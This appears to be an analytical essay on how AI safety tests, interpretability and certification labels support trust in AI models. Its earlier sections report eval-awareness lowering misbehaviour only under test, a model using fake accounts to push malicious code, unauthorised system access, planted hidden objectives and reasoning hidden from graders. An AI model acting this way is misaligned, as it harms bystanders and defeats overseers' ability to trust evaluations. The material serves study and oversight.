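Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect in Mythos 5.2. An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line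 saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a few days on this and used a single task, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they examined handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

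These results may be consistent, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. This is only a guess, since the two experiments used different tasks. If it is right, testers should worry less about whether a model suspects a test and more about what it thinks the test is for. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. For everyday behaviour, this would supply some of the missing information about how much passing a test shows, but it cannot do so for a disaster that has never occurred.

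What a good test result shows can depend on why the model did well. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by people unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. Newer models behaved better in later experiments, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Customers can expect the improvement to carry over into real use if it came from better training, but not if the newer models were better at spotting the test.

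A bad result is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its intentions.

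Making tests more realistic would help with all of this, but it can also put bystanders at risk. AISI had given the models internet access because real attackers would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its most dangerous tests after the incident, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most testing by October. The new limits protect bystanders, but they may also make the tests less like a real attack.

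### From scores to safety conclusions

A company also has to explain why its results mean that a model is safe. In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to do this in their reports.

For example, OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not crossed its high-risk threshold, which concerned helping novices create known biological threats, though it thought its models were close. The conclusion may have been correct, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. But OpenAI did not explain why results that looked alarming were compatible with safety, or what results would have changed its mind, so readers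 could not check how it got from the scores to its conclusion.

Critics also suspected that companies were getting weaker results from their models than a determined user would. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the outside evaluator METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model.

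Anthropic's reports, at least, had become more explicit by late 2026. Its *Risk Report* breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so a critic can say which one fails. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its conclusion about biological weapons on specific weaknesses that the model shares with an earlier one. It also gives a number for AI research, reporting that the company's internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

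Outsiders can use numerical estimates to challenge a developer's conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. On that basis, Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, a disagreement that could hardly have begun in 2025.

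In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model remained below its threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic still gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", but that it usually decides well. An observer who accepts such a verdict is trusting Anthropic's judgement as well as its tests.

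### Access on the company's terms

That would matter less if outsiders could check the judgement themselves. A company's own testers can work honestly and still contribute to safety-washing if managers choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that some internal audit teams have some independence from the people building the product, but they do not consider it enough for credible assurance.

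Preparing to share test records with an outside reviewer can help a company find incidents it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting records to share with METR. METR did not find the incident, but Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it without the plan to share the records. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

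Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents it had disclosed. A reporting system deserves more trust if bad news can change its conclusions.

Government testers can point to practical benefits too. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding faults before release, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI working with companies to strengthen their safeguards. It is difficult to say how much safer this has made any particular model. Safeguards became much harder to break over the same period, but the companies were also working on them for their own reasons. And when a developer fixes the faults that testers found, passing a later test shows mainly that those faults are gone. If testers found five serious faults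 in two weeks, an observer might reasonably suspect that more remain.

Some critics think this arrangement does more harm than good. They argue that finding a dangerous ability achieves little unless a law stops the company from releasing the model, and they knew of no outside evaluation that had blocked or delayed a release. They also object that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Evaluators rely on the companies for access and often hire from them, so they have reason to keep their criticism mild.

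Defenders reply that the European Union and several American states already have AI laws, and that evaluators helped bring about some of them. Legislators can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. The United States regulated drugs under weaker rules for decades before a 1962 law made manufacturers prove that their products were both safe and effective. As for hiring, financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee, because that is where the expertise is.

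The objection about the burden of proof seems the most serious to methodical observers of testing, because tests are bad at showing that an ability is absent. A rule that permits release whenever tests find nothing treats weak evidence as sufficient. But that is a reason for a stricter rule, which would need good tests even more.

Recent events support the complaint about access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had for the first time played no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. Access is voluntary, so Anthropic was free to leave AISI out. AISI did test a later model, Mythos 5.2, before release. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. That would work only if the public heard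 about refusals.

Access to people can matter as much as access to models, since an auditor at AAL-2 relies on staff interviews to learn whether a company follows its own rules. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press, the company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. One of them reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

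The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, the dispute could make audits less informative. If employees believe they might be fired for speaking frankly to an auditor, they will say less, and the auditor may not realise what she has missed. But a company that cannot enforce confidentiality will be reluctant to let auditors see anything sensitive. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an auditor would protect both employees and the company.

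A more formal arrangement at OpenAI began in December. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at the company reviewing its tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of past test transcripts, which is more access than outside evaluators have generally had. The pilot resembles AAL-2 in some respects, but is shorter and covers much less of the company.

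OpenAI keeps considerable control over the assessment. It approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how likely the assessment was to catch a given problem.

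## How much looking inside a model can show

Two models can give the same safe answers for different reasons. One may refuse to help with a cyberattack because its training made refusal a habit, and the other because it has recognised a test. Both pass, so an observer can't tell them apart by the result. Mechanistic interpretability might distinguish them, because the computations behind the two refusals should differ. Researchers have used its tools to find things that ordinary tests missed, but the tools also miss a lot, and outsiders can seldom check the results.

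### How researchers find concepts in numbers

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. No programmer chose what these numbers mean. Most neurons, the units that each output one number, respond to many unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret one at a time.

Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons at once. The working hypothesis is that an activation **x** is roughly a weighted sum of concepts:

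**x** ≈ a₁**f₁** + a₂**f₂** + a₃**f₃** + …

Each **f** is the direction for one concept, and each weight a is how strongly that concept is present. Nearly all the weights are zero at any moment. For a sentence about a funeral in the rain, the weights for grief and rain would be large, and the weight for tax law would be zero.

A **probe** measures one chosen concept. To build one for dishonesty, a researcher collects activations from honest and dishonest statements and finds the direction that best separates them. She can then score new text by how far its activations point in that direction. Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering,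 which means adding or subtracting the direction and observing what changes.

Researchers use a **sparse autoencoder** to look for concepts they haven't named in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few directions, called features, from a huge dictionary. People, or another AI system, then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

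### One answer, traced from start to finish

A list of concepts does not explain a model's answer, because it leaves out how one concept leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced such steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

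The researchers began by building a more readable stand-in for the model, using a method set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The stand-in replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features that approximate what the neurons do. They then calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others on this one sentence, discarded the weak influences and grouped related features together. The main path looked like this:

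1. "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activated features for capitals, which activated features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together promoted "Austin".

This described the stand-in, so it was still only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Memorisation alone would not explain that result, though the model did use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

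The Sacramento test is a good example of what makes an explanation trustworthy, because it confirmed a specific prediction that would probably have failed if the explanation had been false. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method takes as given how the model moves information between words, and it leaves gaps where the stand-in and the real model differ. Researchers can choose examples that work, but a court or regulator would need an explanation of one particular decision, which today's tools would often fail to give.

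### Why explanations might earn trust

Amodei argues that many worries about AI come from its opacity. Developers cannot predict all of a model's mistakes, so banks and operators of safety-critical systems cannot put limits on how badly it might go wrong. Behavioural tests are less useful for detecting deception, since a deceptive model would behave well when watched. Amodei compares testing for deception this way to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

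Internal evidence could also settle disputes. Some people find the theoretical case for AI deception convincing and others find it laughable. Amodei sympathises with both, because nobody has been able to catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts in a real situation. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably detect lying, power-seeking and many other faults. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, though Amodei was more confident in a timeline of five to ten years.

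Amodei's essay says that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to adoption in some fields, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. If that is right, interpretability could permit uses that good test scores alone would not. But Amodei names no lender that has held back for this reason. A rejected applicant also needs to know which facts counted against her, so someone would have to translate a trace through hundreds of features into those terms without distorting it. The law gives lenders a reason to want faithful explanations, but they can also avoid the problem by automating their decisions with a simpler scoring formula.

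Amodei discloses a commercial interest here. He writes in the essay that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into an advantage in industries that pay a premium for explanations.

### The search for a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a fault that a model was hiding. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. They taught it about 52 invented quirks of these graders, such as a liking for chocolate in any recipe, and then trained it to conceal what it was doing. Four teams who did not know the secret investigated the model:

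| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and samples of its training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Conversation with the model only, as a customer would have | No |

This is good evidence that access matters. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and by Amodei's account only some of them used interpretability tools productively. The researchers also sometimes got the model to reveal the secret without looking at its internals, by having it write the user's next message instead of its own.

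A later replication on an openly available model was less encouraging. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that the same trick stopped working once they had trained their model to resist questioning. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that was active whenever the model exploited a quirk. But in ordinary text the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they were unsure whether it would have led an investigator to the secret.

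In March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model with different sets of tools. With conversation alone, it found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which generated varied prompts without looking inside the model, raised that to above 50%. Interpretability tools gave mixed results and helped mainly with models that were easier to investigate.

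There were exceptions among models that quietly pushed back against AI regulation. In one group of these models, the investigator never found the behaviour through conversation, but found it 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In another case, the investigator used a sparse autoencoder to find that features for "AI governance and oversight" were unusually active on everyday prompts, then confirmed the bias by asking about policy.

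These success rates make every method look better than it is, since the investigator could make up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. That matters for trust, because a check that flags every model cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Some tools did produce misleading signs of bad behaviour. The investigator also often failed to use good evidence from the tools, which suggests that better tools alone won't be enough.

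### Why a clean scan proves little

Nanda once thought that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe, but he changed his mind. His *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) accepts that behavioural tests are deeply flawed and argues that interpretability is just as flawed. Interpretability tools leave part of every model unexplained, and researchers have no known correct explanations to check their own against. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools cannot read.

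Nanda's most important point for public trust is that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a model may have missed one. Nobody knows how much of a model they would have to understand before they could rule it out. One reader of the post suggested that current explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts they address. If researchers do find such a mechanism, they can check it by other means, so interpretability is better at giving people a reason to distrust a model than a reason to trust it. Nanda still wants it as one layer of protection among several, with probes that take little compute used to pick out cases for a closer look.

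By late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team would instead work on specific safety problems, starting with the simplest method that might solve them. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on. The team had expected probes built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. It still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued that researchers should measure progress by results on concrete tasks.

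AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic. It doubts that researchers can understand a neural network by breaking it down into its parts, and points to more than a decade of effort with few practical results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that AI urgently needs deep theories, much as epidemiology needs genetics. Both could be right, since a science can deserve funding for decades before anyone should rely on it to certify a product. For a buyer or regulator deciding now, the sceptics' evidence matters more.

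### How an explanation can convince and be wrong

Researchers met this problem before today's language models. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a program to its answer. If a program labels a photograph "bird" and the map lights up the bird, the explanation looks right. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the programs' weights with random numbers, which erased what the programs had learned. Some popular saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. They had mostly been tracing the edges of objects, and viewers had taken the outline of a bird for evidence of how the program recognised one. Other methods passed the test, so each method has to be checked separately.

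Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to language models. They first made artificial data from 3,200 concepts they had chosen, so they knew which concepts there were to find, as researchers don't with real models. In the more realistic version of this test, four types of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which would usually be considered a good result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and the best recovered 43%.

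They then compared normal sparse autoencoders, trained on real language models, with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values or held near random starting points. These versions did almost as well as the normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features were, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether changing a feature changes the model's output as intended. One of the versions was only partly random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. Even so, a developer's report of readable, high-scoring features does not show that those features are the concepts the model uses.

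This result does not overturn the Dallas example, which used a different tool and passed its own test. But it means outsiders should ask for that kind of test, which checks a specific prediction about a specific model, and give little weight to a label that merely looks sensible.

Newer tools that describe activations in plain English may make the problem worse. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, warns that the reasoning these tools report can be made up, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. A regulator or journalist would find a fluent paragraph the easiest form of explanation to use, but it also gives the fewest clues that something is wrong.

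### Internal evidence before release

Developers already use some of these methods when deciding how much to trust their own tests. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. According to Google DeepMind's account, it scored so well because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations linked to that recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which are much more complex.

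This is probably the clearest case of interpretability correcting a false impression of safety, although Anthropic still released the model. Subtracting a direction can have side effects that look like misbehaviour, so the 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. But it did show that the 0% was not reliable evidence of safety.

Anthropic later used internal evidence more widely in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on the model's internals. *Section 4b*, part of a set of outside notes on the card, describes how an automated system watched for features linked to deception, distress and cheating on tasks during training. The system picked out transcripts in which such a feature was in the top 1% of its range, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, in the same notes, lists feature labels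 such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4a*, the model also occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work, and about hiding things from the grader, without writing any of this down, so a reviewer who read only its written reasoning would have missed it.

In June 2026, the system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability evidence suggested that the model represented these actions as transgressions while it took them. Teaching the model the rules more clearly might solve the problem if it had misunderstood them, but not if it already represented its actions as transgressions.

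Evidence from inside the models still supports only part of Anthropic's overall judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, the company claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four arguments for this claim. Three concern its experience with earlier models and its training methods, and only the fourth relies on its assessment of the models themselves.

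Outsiders can check very little of this. To repeat the analysis, they would need the model's weights, the dictionary of features and the rules for deciding what counts as a worrying signal. Published figures can be hard to interpret, even for a careful reader. cheema found the wording around Anthropic's 43% figure for test awareness in Mythos 5.2 too confusing, and the disclosure too incomplete, to tell how common the problem was. The methods are easier to check. The models and code for *AuditBench* are public, so anyone with enough computing power can measure how often a tool succeeds on a model whose secret is known.

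### Who can use the evidence

Experts inside a company gain the most, because they can follow up a suspicious signal with another experiment. Their gain depends on whether interpretability tools catch different faults from behavioural tests. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that behavioural tests would catch half of such models. If the model passes, her estimate should fall to about 5%. If a probe would also catch 40% of the dangerous models that those tests miss, and it finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 3%. If the probe catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, her estimate should stay at about 5%. The *AuditBench* results suggest that many interpretability tools are closer to this last case, with a few valuable exceptions.

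A regulator who receives only a diagram and a confident summary is relying mostly on the developer's word, so regulators can benefit from looking inside a model only through someone with access to its internals. The second of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose includes partial access, which might be enough to rerun a probe. An auditor could go further by asking the developer to predict how suppressing a particular feature will change the model's behavior, then suppressing it herself. Lindsey and colleagues similarly fixed their feature labels before measuring the effects of their interventions.

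Members of the public can do almost nothing with the raw evidence, and finding out how they respond to it would take experiments. One reader of Nanda's post doubted that internal evidence could convince other people that a model was deceptive. Another replied that it might if the evidence were odd enough, such as a model reasoning about bioengineering while writing a cake recipe.

A bad finding is easier to share if it leads to behaviour that anyone can see. In the *AuditBench* example, the features pointed to AI regulation, but the proof came from asking the model about policy and reading its slanted answers, which a newspaper could print. A scan that finds nothing wrong produces no comparable evidence, so anyone relying on it has to trust whoever carried it out.

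## Experiments on certificates and safety labels

A certificate may be the only safety evidence that most users of an AI system see, and researchers have tested how people react to one. Typically, they describe an AI system to volunteers, tell some of them that an outside body has checked it, and ask everyone how much they trust it and whether they would use it. Some of these experiments found large effects and others found almost none. Most used invented products, so they can show whether certificates persuade people but not whether that trust is justified.

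### Studies in which labels raised trust

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023), an early study, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people, a sample that matched the Swiss census. Labels made people more trusting and more willing to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well a system performs. This finding is less encouraging for safety certificates, which are largely about performance.

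de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments, using scenarios borrowed from the Swiss study. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Some of them also saw a label for "trustworthy AI" and an explanation of what it meant. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and mostly living in Germany. The label raised their trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points and their intention to use such systems by 1.10. In the second experiment, with 232 participants, the same label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points and intention to use by 2.21. A more detailed label, which listed seven European requirements for trustworthy AI, raised trust by about half a point more than the simple label did. The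 simple label's effect roughly doubled between two nearly identical experiments, so neither gives a reliable estimate of its size.

The third experiment is a better guide. It had 846 participants, recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, and each of them rated two systems in turn. For about half of them, the first system had the detailed label and the second had none. For the others, neither system had a label. The average ratings were:

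| | First system, with label | First system, no label | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, after an unlabelled one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised trust in the first system's competence by 0.79 points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a substantial effect for one picture and a paragraph of text. Intention to use the system rose less, from an average of 3.40, which indicates mild reluctance, to 4.04, which is about the middle of the scale.

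The last two columns show that people who had just seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one about 0.3 points lower on both competence and intention to use. The smaller difference for goodwill could be due to chance. A label can therefore move trust from one product to another without raising it overall. Assuming people consider every system on the market equally often and the effects stay the same size, the label would raise average intention to use only if more than about 31% of systems carried it.

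The spillover is probably weaker in real shops. Participants read that the second system had not received a certification label, which few sellers would volunteer. Lower trust is appropriate if unlabelled systems really are worse, but it would be unfair to a careful small company that cannot afford certification. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost at least $300,000.

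### Traffic lights and missing labels

A pass-or-fail certificate doesn't show whether a product barely passed or did very well. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded alternative on 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria. Each rated 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most of these had a green, yellow or red light showing how well they met the European requirements, and the rest had none.

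Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green, and people said they would pay more for a better colour. The trust ratings were more than 10²³¹ times more likely if the colours had an effect than if they had none. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Such strong evidence is unsurprising, because each participant saw all three colours and had little else to go on. Pfeuffer also added advertising slogans to half the products, but they made no difference.

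On average, people rated products without a light much like products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer (2025) had already found this in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, with 102 people and labels for data security. In that experiment, people rated the unlabelled products before they knew about the labels, so they might just have picked the middle of the scale. The 2026 experiment mixed labelled and unlabelled products, and the result was the same.

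This creates a problem for voluntary labels. In the standard economic argument, sellers reveal their quality without any law to make them. The best sellers publish their results, buyers become suspicious of the rest, the next best publish theirs, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) call this "unraveling" in *When Life Gives You AI*. The argument fails if buyers assume that a silent seller is average. A company that expects a red light then does better to show none, and one that expects yellow gains nothing by paying for the test. Buyers would see mostly green lights and overrate products without a label. This is a good reason for the law to require graded labels, as Pfeuffer wants.

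### Studies in which labels made little difference

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 (the paper's abstract wrongly gives €10,000). Participants chose how much of it to hand to an online bank's adviser. For one group the adviser was a human. The other three groups got an AI system called FinBot, with different information about its quality:

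- nothing about any checks;
- a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars;
- a **formal verification**, meaning a mathematical proof that a program will behave in a stated way for every possible input.

Average trust in FinBot, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.16 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Trust was slightly lower with the certificate or the proof, but the differences are small enough to be chance. With about 130 people in each group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in de Almeida and colleagues' British sample. The proof did make people feel that they understood FinBot better.

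Half the participants then learned that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, about twice the effect of the label in the British experiment. The text had attributed the result partly to the market, so people's trust in FinBot depended on luck as well as skill.

The paper's title asks whether verification might be "decisive for investment behavior", but the results don't show whether it affects investment at all. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified FinBot and €50,000 with each of the other two. The averages were closer, at about €56,000 for the verified version and €52,000 for the unchecked one, and the amounts varied so much from person to person that chance could easily explain the gap. The data are compatible with verification changing the average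 investment by anything from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, also found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. That might be because they found the seal convincing, or because people who trust institutions also tend to trust products. Participants understood verification seals the least, though they wanted verification the most.

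Researchers in Germany also found that the issuer matters. They showed 203 people certificates with different features, and the choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy an AI system seemed. Certificates that companies awarded themselves had almost no effect. For risky uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI system itself more than one for the way the company develops or manages its AI. If buyers in general share that preference, an audit of a developer's practices may reassure them less than a test of its product, even where the audit is more informative.

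*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) is a weaker test of labels than its title suggests. It gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked about systems that help drivers plan routes, park and steer. The choice of word had no significant effect on how much people blamed the AI or how confident they would feel using it. Answers differed on only two of the eight questions about accepting the technology. People who read "trustworthy" were more likely to think that the AI would be easy to learn and that it cared about their well-being.

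The first of those differences was only just significant, and with eight questions, one such result could easily be due to chance. The second may come from the definition of trustworthy AI, which stated that it should care about ethical norms. More importantly, nobody in the study saw a certificate. The word "trustworthy" made cars little more appealing than "reliable" did, but because every participant read a favourable word, the study leaves open whether either word works better than using neither.

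### Why the results disagree

The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes explain the difference. People have more reason to look for reassurance when they have more to lose, and the Swiss survey supports this explanation. But in the British experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, some people rated systems for jobs and degree applications while others rated systems that recommend music and television series, and the label worked about equally well for both. Tausch and colleagues put a large inheritance at stake and found no effect. Imagined stakes may also be a poor substitute for real ones. When the British participants rated how much the outcome would matter to them, the supposedly high-stakes systems scored only between 4 and 5 out of 7.

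Familiarity with the label doesn't explain the results either. TÜV is very well known in Germany, but its certificate didn't help FinBot, while a label that de Almeida and colleagues had invented helped MyJob a lot.

Another theory, from research on website seals, is that a seal helps a product people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it enough. This could explain why some labels fail, but it fits these two experiments badly. Without a label, trust in MyJob's competence and trust in FinBot were both just above the middle of their scales, so FinBot had as much room to improve as MyJob.

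I'd look first at what the participants read.

 

In the British experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told people that TÜV had checked FinBot's standards and processes, but added that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This honest warning may have cancelled the certificate's effect. If so, companies have a reason to prefer vague certificates, because they will gain less trust from certificates that state their limits.

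The warning can't be the whole explanation, because people who read about the proof learned that FinBot would reliably deliver the right results, and they still did not trust it more. They may not have understood what a proof was. None of these experiments showed the same certificate with and without a warning, which would be an easy way to test the warning's effect.

People's judgments probably also depend on what they compare a system with. In the British experiment, everyone learned that certificates for AI exist, and people who saw an unlabelled system read that it had none. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect both a better view of labelled systems and a worse view of unlabelled ones. People who saw the unchecked FinBot read nothing about certificates, so they had no reason to mark it down for lacking one. The comparison was even more obvious in Pfeuffer's traffic-light experiment,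 because each person saw red and green products within minutes. Participants in such a study can also guess what the researcher expects, and some will answer accordingly.

It is harder to say whether people would act on the trust they report. In the FinBot experiment, differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much imaginary money participants invested, so the two were loosely related. Tausch and colleagues are planning a follow-up with incentives that give the decision some real stakes.

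### Persuasion without evidence

MyJob does not exist, so nobody can say whether the people who trusted it were right. We also can't judge whether people were right to trust Pfeuffer's fridges. Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random, so a fridge that was green for one person could be red for the next. This was a sensible way to separate the effect of the light from the effect of the product, and it showed that trust followed the label. Pfeuffer also concludes that labels help people calibrate their trust, but the experiment cannot show this because the colours contained no information about the fridges.

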